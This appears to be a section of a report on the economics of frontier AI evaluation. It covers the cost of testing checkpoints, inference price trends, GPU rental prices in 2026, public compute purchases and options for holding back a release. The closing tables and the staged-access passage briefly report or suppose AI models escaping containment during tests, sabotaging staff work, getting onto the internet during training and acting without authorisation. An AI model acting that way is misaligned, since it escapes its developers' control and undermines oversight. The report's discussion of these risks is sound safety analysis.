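### The price of testing many checkpoints

The case for early testing requires testing often, and part of the cost recurs with each checkpoint tested. Pythia, a family of 16 small models from the research group EleutherAI, is an extreme example, with 154 published checkpoints per model, or 2,464 in all. EvalEval cites a warning from Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating so many checkpoints may cost more than pretraining the models.

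Frontier developers are far from that point. In the $100,000 example, testing each checkpoint after the first costs $70,000 because the tasks already exist. Four tests during development, as in the nine-month schedule, would cost $310,000, or about 0.6% of a $50 million training run.

Testing 20 checkpoints in full would cost $1.43 million. If the developer had a short version of the test that cost $1,000 per run, running it on all 20 and the full test on only three would cost $260,000. The saving depends on the short test picking the right three, so it is safest to choose one of the three in advance, such as the checkpoint that staff will use.

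### Two trends in opposite directions

Models that reason step by step usually do better if they can reason for longer, which costs more. But the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. Cottier found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied old prices from archived web pages by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, because a model with a low price per token may use so many tokens that it costs more overall. They then estimated how the cost changed over time for models with the same score, concentrating on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

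The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of roughly 3 per year to better methods, and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. But the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

Prices can fall while the best model becomes more expensive to run. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computing, so the best model costs ten times as much to run as before. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending. A tester whose budget stayed the same might therefore miss much of the progress.

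The fall in price is the better documented of the two trends, but estimates of its speed vary. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on any of five benchmarks. They found that the cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that in one case the cost of answering a science question fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months.

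Zhu found a much slower fall in the price per token for models of the same capability, about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (plausible range 10% to 59%). In November, Zhu withdrew an earlier result for the price per completed task because the data couldn't show whether that price had fallen or risen. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model needs for a task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

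This doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman, because Zhu followed the prices of models across the whole market, while they followed the cheapest model for each score. Zhu had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest costs. A tester who can use any model should expect a rate closer to Emberson and Roodman's, and one tied to a particular provider may save much less.

People also disagree about how long high running costs will last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by getting them to produce longer outputs, which users pay for every time they run the model. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The high cost of any one capability may be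 temporary, but a tester who always studies the newest model keeps paying the early, higher price.

### Why longer tasks cost more

Harder tests are also longer. Bova found that the cost of running AI models on tasks in METR's data typically doubled whenever the time a human would need doubled. A task that takes a human eight hours therefore costs about eight times as much as one that takes an hour.

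Let *x* be the task length on a scale where each unit is a doubling. The cost of a task is then proportional to 2^*x*. If a test includes *r* tasks per doubling, from a shortest length *b* to a longest length *u*, its total cost is proportional to

(*r* / ln 2) × (2^*u* − 2^*b*).

The longest tasks account for most of a test's cost. In a test with tasks from 1 to 64 hours, half of the money goes on tasks longer than about 32 hours. A developer that halves its budget by dropping the longest tasks can still test five of the six doublings in task length. With a tenth of the budget, it can only test tasks of up to about seven hours. Such cuts delayed detection in Bova's simulation when the testers used a weighted score.

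The link between task length and cost gives a second way to predict the cost of testing the newest models. If testers lengthen their tasks as fast as time horizons grow, the growth rates in the previous section imply that model use would cost 1.9 to 4.1 times as much after six months. Gundlach and colleagues' rates imply that it would cost 1.7 to 4.2 times as much. The close agreement is partly luck, because Gundlach and colleagues studied fixed benchmarks on which newer models reasoned for longer, while Bova studied longer tasks, and a tester may face both increases at once.

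### Putting off a $100,000 test for six months

If a cost changes by a factor of *k* each year, it changes by √*k* in six months. Suppose first that the whole $100,000 pays for model use. If the cost of testing the same capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the test would cost $100,000/√5 to $100,000/√10 in six months, or about $45,000 to $32,000. If the cost of testing the newest model rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, that test would cost about $173,000 to $424,000.

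"The same capability" means that a newer, cheaper model can now do what the old one did. The old model's price hardly changes. Zhu found that prices for the same model fell by only 7% a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model whose token prices had changed. A developer that tests the same model six months late would save about $3,000.

The last column of the table uses the earlier hypothetical bill, in which only $40,000 is for model use and everything else stays the same.

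| Model tested after six months | Change in price per year | If all $100,000 is model use | If $40,000 is model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 7% lower | $97,000 | $99,000 |
| A cheaper model of equal capability, at Zhu's rate | 40% lower | $77,000 | $91,000 |
| A cheaper model of equal capability, at Gundlach and colleagues' rate | 5 to 10 times lower | $32,000–45,000 | $73,000–78,000 |
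| The newest model | 3 to 18 times higher | $173,000–424,000 | $129,000–230,000 |

So waiting saves a developer much money only if it is willing to test a different model from the one it was worried about. That could make sense for a government that wants to know whether cheap models can now help with a cyberattack, but it makes little sense for a developer whose staff have been using the untested model for six months. Cottier's talk gives another reason not to wait for the price to fall. Once a capability is cheap to test, it is also cheap to use, so the tests would come too late to prepare anyone for its spread.

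All these figures depend on past rates continuing, which is doubtful. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of reaching a level of performance fell by 66% a quarter when that level was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. If those rates held for six months, the $100,000 test would cost about $12,000 for a new capability and $46,000 for a two-year-old one. Prices also fall in jumps. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months when new models entered the market, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026, so a developer could wait six months and save nothing.

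The benchmarks may also be a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, is the closest to a hacking test of the three that Gundlach and colleagues used. Their estimate for it is so uncertain that the $100,000 test could cost anywhere from $18,000 to $121,000 after six months, even for the same capability. They left out newer agent benchmarks, which they say are becoming prohibitively expensive. The estimates for the best-scoring models depend on only five to seven models per benchmark, and the data end in November 2025.

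Finally, the rates describe what customers pay. A developer that tests its own model pays for chips and electricity, and gives up other uses of the chips. Its costs might fall more slowly than its prices if competition is cutting its profit margin, or faster if it keeps the savings as profit.

### Whether late fixes cost more

A late test may also cost more because the developer discovers problems later. Software engineers have long believed that late discovery is very expensive. The belief goes back largely to Barry Boehm's work in the 1970s and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, in which fixing a mistake in a large project cost about 100 times as much at delivery as in the first stages. This is plausible, since one wrong sentence in a plan can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code.

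*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the evidence and found it thin. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. A table in one later paper listed nine "studies", but only Boehm's used data from real projects.

They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had recorded when they introduced each mistake, when they removed it and how long they had spent on reviews and tests. A typical design mistake took 11 minutes to deal with in a design review and 14 minutes in the final tests with users. For mistakes in the requirements, the time rose from 13 minutes to 24 in system testing, and for the slowest tenth, from 42 minutes to more than two hours. The only statistically significant increase was for mistakes made in planning, which took three times as long to fix if the team found them when testing individual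 pieces of code. Menzies and colleagues concluded that fixing mistakes late carried no general penalty.

Their study is good evidence against treating Boehm's figure as a law, but weak evidence that late fixes to AI models are cheap. All the teams used the same management method, with frequent reviews, which may have stopped mistakes from spreading. The projects were also small, with half taking two months or less, and Boehm had found that costs rose less steeply in small projects. Most importantly, the data don't cover fixes made after delivery. For large projects, engineers at Toshiba reported that fixing a mistake after delivery cost 137 times as much as fixing it early, and engineers at IBM reported 117 times, though neither group published its data.

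AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, because nobody can find the faulty line and change it. A developer may have to retrain the model, add a filter around it or restrict who can use it, and then repeat its tests. Researchers could test whether safety training takes more computing when it is added late. They could train copies of the same model, add the same safety training at different stages and compare how much computing each copy needs to reach the same rate of misbehaviour. They would have to measure misbehaviour at the end of training, because later training might undo an early fix, and the developer would then have to repeat it.

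A developer can still work out how much the answer matters. If a test has a 20% chance of finding a problem that would cost $500,000 to fix now, the expected cost of waiting is 20% of the increase in that cost.

| Cost of the fix if the developer waits | Expected extra cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | $20,000 |
| 3 times as much | $200,000 |
| 100 times as much | $9.9 million |

In the first case, a developer could reasonably decide that waiting would do it little harm. In the third, the late fix matters far more than any change in the test's price. Developers could narrow this range by keeping records like those Menzies and colleagues used. For each problem, the records would include when it first appeared in a checkpoint, when a test found it, and how much staff time and computing the fix took.

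The table leaves out any harm to people who used the model, or were attacked with it, before the developer fixed it.

### How estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to budget for only one run. Tests need repeat runs, and some runs fail. EvalEval reports that errors in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks. If a tester has to discard those runs, it needs on average about 1.67 attempts for each usable result. If the discarded runs cost as much as the others, spending on model use in the $100,000 example would rise from $40,000 to about $67,000.

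Leaving out the cost of building tasks makes testing the newest model look much cheaper than it is. A developer that spent $70,000 on running and staffing its last test might budget the same amount for the next one. But if its models can already do nearly all the old tasks, it needs new ones. If those cost $240,000 to build and only two models use them before they become too easy, each model's share is $120,000, which is more than the entire $70,000 budget.

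People also mistake a difference between two models' bills for a change in the price of testing. The $9,500 for PaperBench appears in an article from April 2026, but it covers attempts by o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. It is therefore not the price of testing a 2026 model, and the difference between it and a later bill for another model is not inflation. A different scaffold can also change the bill. In one set of tests that EvalEval cites, changing how the agent was set up made identical tasks up to 33 times as expensive. To measure how the price of testing has changed, a developer should run the same tasks with the same scaffold, token limit and number of attempts, and report the old and new models separately.

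## Deciding when to buy computing power

The price of a test also depends on when the tester gets the chips. Waiting for better chips seldom helps a tester, although waiting often makes sense when buying computers because the same money usually buys more computing power a year later. Tests are too short for faster chips to make up for the time spent waiting, and the price of renting most AI chips rose in 2026.

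### Who buys, and in what form

Developers buy the most computing power, mainly to train models and serve customers, and use a small share of it for testing. Governments buy it for university researchers and their own testing institutes, usually through budgets and tenders that take years. Outside evaluators need a lot of it for a few weeks at a time, on dates the developer chooses.

A buyer that owns its GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, pays for them up front and has to find a building, electricity and staff. It can instead reserve capacity in someone else's data centre for a fixed period, or rent by the hour. Hourly rental, which seems ideal for a short test, is often limited to whatever capacity bigger customers have left, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent.

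Large developers dominate the longest contracts, which last four or five years. A single deal may cover 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years.

Outside evaluators can also use free credits from the developer whose model they are testing, as METR does, but the developer decides how many credits to give and how fast the evaluator can use them.

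Evaluators often can't avoid this dependence by buying chips. Developers rarely hand over the weights of an unreleased model, so the model runs on the developer's servers. Evaluators can still use their own chips to test models with published weights, run a grading model, or simulate the network that a model is supposed to attack.

### When waiting finishes a job sooner

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when a researcher with a long calculation should put off buying a computer. They jokingly called the wait "slacking", but the mathematics is sound.

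Suppose a job would take *T* years on the chips a buyer can afford today, and the speed that a dollar buys doubles every *D* years. If the buyer waits *w* years, the same budget buys chips that are 2^(*w*/*D*) times as fast. Counting from today, the job finishes after

*w* + *T* × 2^(−*w*/*D*) years.

The first term is the wait and the second is the shortened job. One more day of waiting adds a day to the first term and takes *T* × (ln 2/*D*) × 2^(−*w*/*D*) days off the second. At the start, when *w* is zero, that saving is *T* × ln 2/*D* days. It is more than a day only if

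*T* > *D*/ln 2.

Each extra day of waiting shortens the job by less than the previous day did. If the first day of waiting shortens it by less than a day, the buyer should start at once. For a job long enough that waiting helps, the best wait is (*D*/ln 2) × ln(*T* × ln 2/*D*) years, after which the job takes *D*/ln 2 years.

Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that speed per dollar doubled every 18 months, which puts the cut-off at 26 months. In their example, a calculation that would take just over 41 months finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year before buying a computer.

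If doubling takes two years, the cut-off is 2.9 years. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. This gives a cut-off of about 2.5 years, with a range of 2.0 to 3.3 years. A four-week test is about a thirtieth as long as the 2.5-year cut-off. If a tester waited four weeks for better chips, the test would take about 21 hours less but finish 27 days later.

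Chips improve in jumps, although the formula assumes smooth improvement. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The cut-off would have been about 17 years in the slow period and about 17 months in the fast one. Someone with a very long job should find out when the next generation will actually be available, because an average rate could mislead them badly. A four-week test is far shorter than either cut-off, so the difference doesn't affect it.

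### The longest worthwhile training run

Training runs last much longer than tests, so waiting could matter more for them. Here the developer has a fixed release date and wants to do as much training as possible before it. If it starts earlier, it trains for longer but on worse chips. The best length for the run is again *D*/ln 2, because the developer faces the same tradeoff between time and speed.

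Epoch AI's 2022 analysis, *The longest training run*, put the limit on a training run's length at 3.55 years if only chips improve. Training methods improve too, and a developer that starts later can use the better ones, so including them cut the limit to 1.22 years. Epoch AI's updated estimate assumes that each year, better methods triple what a given amount of computing can achieve and better chips multiply performance per dollar by 1.35. The limit is then 1/ln(3 × 1.35) years, or 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

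The chip figure of 35% a year is lower than the 49% in Epoch's newer study of chip sales. Using 49% shortens the limit only to eight months, because most of the gain comes from better methods.

A tester can't use that gain, because the model being tested already exists and better training methods would produce a different one. The limit for training is now under nine months, but the cut-off for a test still depends on chips and on any software that runs the same model faster.

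Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be as late as September 2029. After that, a developer that wants to keep increasing its training compute has to use more chips at once, so it has to buy more chips and buy them earlier.

### When waiting saves money

A buyer that cares more about the bill than the finishing date should wait as long as the expected monthly fall in price is worth more than a month's use of the chips.

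The next table shows what a wait would do to a $10 million purchase. The yearly rates are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the rule.

| Assumed price change per year | Wait of one month | Wait of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% fall | Saves $290,000 | Saves $1.6 million |
| No change | No effect | No effect |
| 20% rise | Costs $150,000 | Costs $950,000 |

If prices are flat or rising, waiting saves no money and leaves the buyer without the chips in the meantime. If prices are falling, the buyer has to decide how much a month's use of the chips is worth.

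Rents give a rough estimate of the income a buyer loses by waiting a month. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still in heavy use, cost about $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, so $10 million would buy about 385 of them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the price of completed rentals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour. At that rate, 385 chips in constant use would earn about $770,000 a month. Servers, networking and the building cost extra. If they doubled the total, the money would buy half as many chips, earning about $385,000 a month. That is still more than the $290,000 saved by waiting a month if prices fall 30% a year, although electricity and staff would narrow the difference.

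The market rent for chips can be a poor measure of what a month's use is worth to a tester. If a developer will release a model in March with or without a test, chips that arrive in April are too late for that test, and having them a month earlier would have been worth whatever harm the test would have prevented. A tester with no model to test until June would get little value from chips in March, and it loses by waiting only if prices rise or chips run out.

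### Which way prices moved in 2026

According to SemiAnalysis, the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to fall as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. An evaluator that needed 1,000 H100s for a year would have paid about $14.9 million if it had signed in October, and $20.6 million if it had waited until March for rents to fall.

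Chip rental prices kept rising in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, from October 2026, reports that since January rents had risen 35% for the H100, 160% for its successor, the H200, and 120% for the Blackwell-generation B200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. The figures come from Ornn Data via the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

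Other sources show the same trend in different prices. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, compared Amazon's August and October prices for prepaid blocks of H100 time. The investor Tunguz tracked short-term B200 rents for six weeks in spring. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracked the median advertised price for chips of different ages.

| What the renter gets | Earlier price per chip-hour | Later price per chip-hour | Change |
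|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| H100, prepaid block from Amazon (IntuitionLabs) | $5.19, August 2026 | $5.97, October 2026 | +15% |
| B200, short-term (Tunguz) | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, six weeks later | +114% |
| Chips from 2024 or later (Sarı) | $2.12, October 2024 | $5.45, November 2026 | +157% |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023 (Sarı) | $1.35, October 2024 | $1.60, November 2026 | +19% |
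| Older chips (Sarı) | $1.77, October 2024 | $1.06, November 2026 | −40% |

Prices in the table can be compared only within a row. In mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and $3.53 in advertisements. According to EconoTimes, the two figures come from different data, and the first gives more weight to large rentals, so the 79-cent gap is not a price increase. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November, but that is an "implied" price and can't be compared with the $4.95 in the table. Part of the rise for the newest chips in Sarı's index may also come from newer and better chip models being added to the group.

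When rents rise faster than chips improve, a dollar buys less computing speed over time. A job that starts later on the same budget then also runs more slowly, so waiting delays the result no matter how long the job is. Anyone renting H100s in 2026 was in this position. Buyers of the oldest chips, however, were better off waiting, so an evaluator that only needed to run a small grading model could have saved money by delaying.

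The rise in prices may not last. Prices fell in 2025 before they rose, and in October 2026 investors were selling shares in chip-rental companies because they doubted that so much spending would pay off. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that, in China, a five-year lease was quoted at 3.4% less than a one-year lease in another region. The discount suggests that the provider wasn't certain rents would keep rising, though it may also value the guaranteed income.

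The evidence from 2026 supports reserving chips early for work with a known date. It supports signing a five-year contract much less strongly, because if rents halved after a year, the buyer would overpay for the remaining four. Some of this evidence comes from firms that arrange rentals or invest in AI.

### Memory, delivery and electricity

A shortage can stop a purchase altogether. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Anyone who decided in April to test a model in June would have had trouble renting chips for it at a normal price.

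Developers' early buying made chips scarcer and more expensive for everyone else. They renewed the contracts on their old H100s, so those chips never returned to the market for shorter rentals. Rental companies also saw prices rising and hurried to buy more hardware, which pushed prices up further. Buying early was sensible for each developer, but it also left fewer chips for the evaluators who might want to check its models.

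Memory is one cause of the shortage. AI servers need large amounts of DRAM, the fast working memory in most computers, and of high-bandwidth memory, a stacked version made for AI chips. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

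Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, from November 2026, reports that the memory shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028, and that SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, has sold all its DRAM and high-bandwidth memory through 2029. Customers who used to rely on informal promises now want binding contracts of up to five years, and may have to pay 25% to 30% in advance. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that manufacturers have already committed up to 70% of their capacity under such contracts.

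Higher memory prices also reduced the supply of servers. SemiAnalysis found that manufacturers raised server prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and that some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. Prices also jumped for fibre-optic cable, data-centre space and gas turbines, which some operators use to generate their own electricity.

A buyer who owns its chips, rather than renting them, needs electricity to be available when they arrive. If the chips arrive six months before the power does, the buyer has paid early for machines that are losing value in a warehouse. If the power comes first, the buyer is paying for an empty building. A renter pays the provider to handle this timing.

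### Public purchases

Governments can't respond to prices quickly, because one purchase may take longer than a generation of chips lasts. The UK's next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, has had an especially slow start.

In October 2023 the University of Edinburgh learned that it would host an £800 million supercomputer, due to open in 2025. The university spent £31 million on a new wing to house it, but a new government withdrew the supercomputer's funding on 2 August 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. The government revived the project ten months later, as the UK science and technology department announced in *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* (2025).

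Construction of the building for the UK's £750m national supercomputer began in June 2026, according to *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* reports that the building should be finished by the end of 2027. In autumn 2026, EPCC (2026) was still choosing the machine and hoped to open it to users in the first quarter of 2028.

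The waiting rule shows what the delay might cost. Assume that the machine opens two and a half years late, that the government spends about as much on hardware as it would have, and that chips keep improving at Epoch AI's rate. The new machine would be about 2.8 times as fast as the cancelled one. In 3.9 years from the original opening date, it would have done as much work in total as the old one, and after that it would be ahead. For climate models and drug discovery, which researchers will still be doing in 2030, the cancellation might therefore turn out to have cost little computing. (Memory prices make this optimistic.)

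The calculation doesn't help anyone who needed the machine in 2026. A test can't affect a release that has already happened, so an AI institute that goes without computing power for two years doesn't make up the loss by having more later.

Other public purchases have been simpler. Kelly's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (2026) reported in September that EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe, had chosen the French state-owned company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for a machine called LUMI-AI. In June, the UK announced another machine, which is to cost about $1 billion and use British chips, according to ServerNews' *Великобритания потратит $1 млрд на ИИ-суперкомпьютер с британскими чипами* (2026).

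Very little of this money is specifically for testing frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, through the AI Research Resource (a pool of machines for AI research) and the national supercomputer programme. If that total includes Edinburgh, part of it won't be available until 2028. The UK government has also promised the institute dedicated access, which matters because testers who have only a week with a model can't wait long in a shared queue. CAISI's own computing resources are less clear.

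The UK plans to expand the AI Research Resource at least 20-fold by 2030. If the expansion started in 2025, the resource would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the industry's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At those rates, the resource's size relative to the industry's capacity would fall to a sixth of its 2025 level by 2030.

This matters more because tests need more computing power each year. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covers a briefing in which a UK institute warned that low-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

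A tester can also get more out of the computing power it already has. Optstop, a free tool from the AI Security Institute, keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Suppose a tester plans ten attempts at each of 80 tasks, and half the tasks give a clear result after four. Stopping those early saves 240 of the 800 runs. Stopping early is faster than buying more computing power, but it is risky to stop after four failures if a dangerous skill appears only once in twenty attempts.

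### An evaluator's choices for a four-week test

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to test a model with published weights and needs 100 H100s for four weeks, or 67,200 chip-hours. The bills below use the prices given earlier.

| Form | Bill | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | $2.6 million, for the chips alone | The evaluator needs other work for them after the test |
| One-year contract at the March price | $2.1 million | It pays for 48 weeks it may not need |
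| By the hour from Amazon, at $6.88 | $462,000 | Capacity may have run out |
| Prepaid block from Amazon, at $5.97 | $401,000 | The dates are fixed |
| By the hour at the median advertised price | $237,000 | Capacity may have run out |

The one-year contract costs less than renting at the median hourly price only if the evaluator would otherwise rent for at least about 35 weeks of the year. A new contract probably cost more by October than it did in March, which would push the break-even point above 35 weeks. A busy evaluator might need that much computing time, and several smaller ones could reach it by sharing a contract.

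The prepaid block is 13% cheaper than renting the same chips from Amazon by the hour, so it saves money only if the evaluator uses at least 87% of the block's hours. If the model arrives more than 3.7 days after a 28-day block begins, renting by the hour would have been cheaper. If it arrives two weeks late, half the block is wasted and each useful hour costs almost $12.

Evaluators often get little notice of a release, and the date can still change. A developer can therefore save its evaluators money by setting a firm date for access. Repeated changes to the date can use up their computing budget even if the test window gets no shorter. For a closed model, which runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator should ask for a guaranteed number of runs per day when it asks for the date.

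An evaluator that rents chips by the hour may find none available, and one that reserves them may choose the wrong dates. Credits avoid both problems but leave the evaluator dependent on the company it is judging. An evaluator with enough money could reserve the minimum it needs to produce a useful result and rent the rest if chips are available.

### Whether big purchases bring releases forward

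A developer committed to paying for years of computing may feel that it can't afford to hold a model back. At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 24,000 chips costs about $12 million a week, so a four-week wait for test results would cost about $48 million in rent. Debt adds to the pressure. According to Asianet Newsable, Elon Musk said in October 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its AI data centres. At an assumed rate of 8%, the interest would be about $62 million a week.

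But the developer owes the chip bill whether or not it releases the model. If a month's delay loses it $100 million in sales, the delay costs $100 million, however large the chip bill is. A company that understands this shouldn't release a model early just because it has already spent a lot.

During a wait, the developer can also use the chips to serve its older models, train the next one, or run more tests on the model it is holding back. It may be able to rent them out, since SemiAnalysis has heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. A large purchase may also help testing, because a developer with spare capacity can give outside testers a higher cap without taking chips away from paying customers.

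The argument is stronger for a company that could run out of cash. If it needs revenue from the new model to pay its lenders in June, it can't wait until August for test results, even if waiting would otherwise be sensible. Subletting its chips is least likely to save it when it is short of cash, because a company usually struggles to sell AI services when demand is weak, and weak demand also lowers the rent it can charge for its chips.

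It is hard to tell how much a large computing contract itself adds to the pressure against delay. Companies sign such contracts when they expect large sales, and those expected sales would make delay expensive even without a contract. OpenAI's 11-day training halt in September 2026 shows that a company using chips on this scale can still pause training. The argument that these contracts push developers to release models early rests on incentives, without a documented case of a developer doing so to cover a chip bill.

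Developers could reduce the risk by negotiating for the right to sublet or to move the start date, and by keeping enough cash to pay the rent through a delay of several months. Providers have less reason to agree to such terms during a shortage. In 2026 they were asking for bigger advance payments and longer contracts, and choosing the start dates themselves. A developer that buys during a shortage may get its chips sooner but have less freedom to hold a model back.

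### Buying chips while training is paused

An overhang is computing power or know-how that builds up unused during a pause and could allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. If developers stop training large models but keep buying chips, they could resume with a much bigger training run than any before the pause. They would skip the intermediate models, which might have shown the first signs of a dangerous skill at a level that testers could still handle.

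How large the jump could be depends on how long the pause lasts. The first growth column below uses the 2.6-fold yearly rise in capacity. The second also assumes that training methods keep improving threefold a year, as in Epoch AI's analysis of long training runs.

| Length of pause | Growth from chips alone | Growth from chips and better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.03 times | 1.06 times |
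| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.6 times | 7.8 times |

Short pauses create almost no overhang. At the faster rate, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which used to trigger a full assessment under Anthropic's policy, would take about eight months to build up. The second column probably overstates the overhang, because researchers find better methods partly by training models, which a pause would limit.

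Even a large overhang wouldn't necessarily make AI more capable than it would have been without the pause, because developers would have bought the same chips and trained on them sooner. But the increase comes all at once, so anyone making the overhang argument has to show that a sudden jump later is worse than a gradual rise now. That depends on how people use the pause. If testers spend a year building harder tests and developers improve their security, they may be better prepared for the jump than they would have been for the gradual rise. If they do neither, they lose the warning signs that a gradual rise would have given them and gain nothing in return.

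Developers that pause could avoid the overhang by also not buying chips, but a rival that hasn't paused could buy them instead. Deliveries may also continue after a pause begins, because contracts last up to five years and are partly paid in advance. A long pause might, however, lead manufacturers to expect fewer sales and build fewer factories, which would make the overhang smaller than the table suggests.

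An October 2026 opinion piece in Observer argued that investment in chips and data centres should continue while companies release new models more slowly. Training would continue under that plan, so chips wouldn't sit unused and developers could test each intermediate model. But companies would have models the public hadn't seen, and the dangers of theft and internal misuse would remain.

Buying chips during a training pause can be justified if they are used for testing, since more test runs are always useful. But a company could switch the same chips to training on the day the pause ends. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the purchase if a government institute owned the chips, or if the developer had agreed to increase the size of its training runs in steps. If effective compute grew 7.8-fold during a 12-month pause, a developer that at most doubled the amount it used in each successive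 run would need three runs to catch up, and could test the model after each one.

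## Deciding whether to hold a model back

If a developer reaches its planned release date before its testers have finished, it can release the model anyway, release it to a small group first (staged access), hold the release, keep its own staff from using the model for real work, or put off training the next model. It can also combine some of these.

| Choice | What it stops | What can go on | Danger that remains |
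|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Nothing | Everything, including the tests | Anything the tests would have found |
| Staged access | Use by the general public | Use by staff and chosen customers | Theft, misuse by those users, harm the model does by itself |
| Hold the release | Use by outsiders other than testers | Staff use, more training, testing | Theft, misuse by staff, harm the model does by itself |
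| Hold internal deployment | Real work with the model | Contained tests, work with older models | Theft, escape during a test |
| Hold the next training run | A more capable successor | Use, sale and testing of existing models | Anything existing models can do |

The best choice depends on which test is unfinished. Holding back the release removes most of the danger if testers don't yet know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but not if they don't know whether it sabotages the work that staff give it. Delaying the next training run makes sense when the company doubts that its security or monitoring could cope with a stronger model, but it does nothing about the model already being tested.

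Staged access reduces risk by limiting how many people could misuse a model. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use it for a serious attack. A first group of 200 would have about a 0.2% chance of including such a person, while 10 million users would include about 100. Vetting the first group lowers that chance further. But if the danger is that the model itself breaks out of its task, 200 busy users may be enough to trigger it.

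In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group first, and it used staged access again for GPT-6 Astra in September. The argument for staged access is strongest when a model is good at hacking, because the first users can fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model. OpenAI calls this period a "defenders window", a phrase from its president, Greg Brockman. The window lasts only as long as the open-model gap described earlier.

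### What developers held back in 2026

Developers stopped very different things in 2026, although headlines called most of them pauses.

| What the company held | When | Length | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | August | At least 10 days | To study smaller runs and check safeguards |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | From September | 11 days | A model in training got onto the internet |
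| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | No end date announced | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model | November to January | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse | Misuse |
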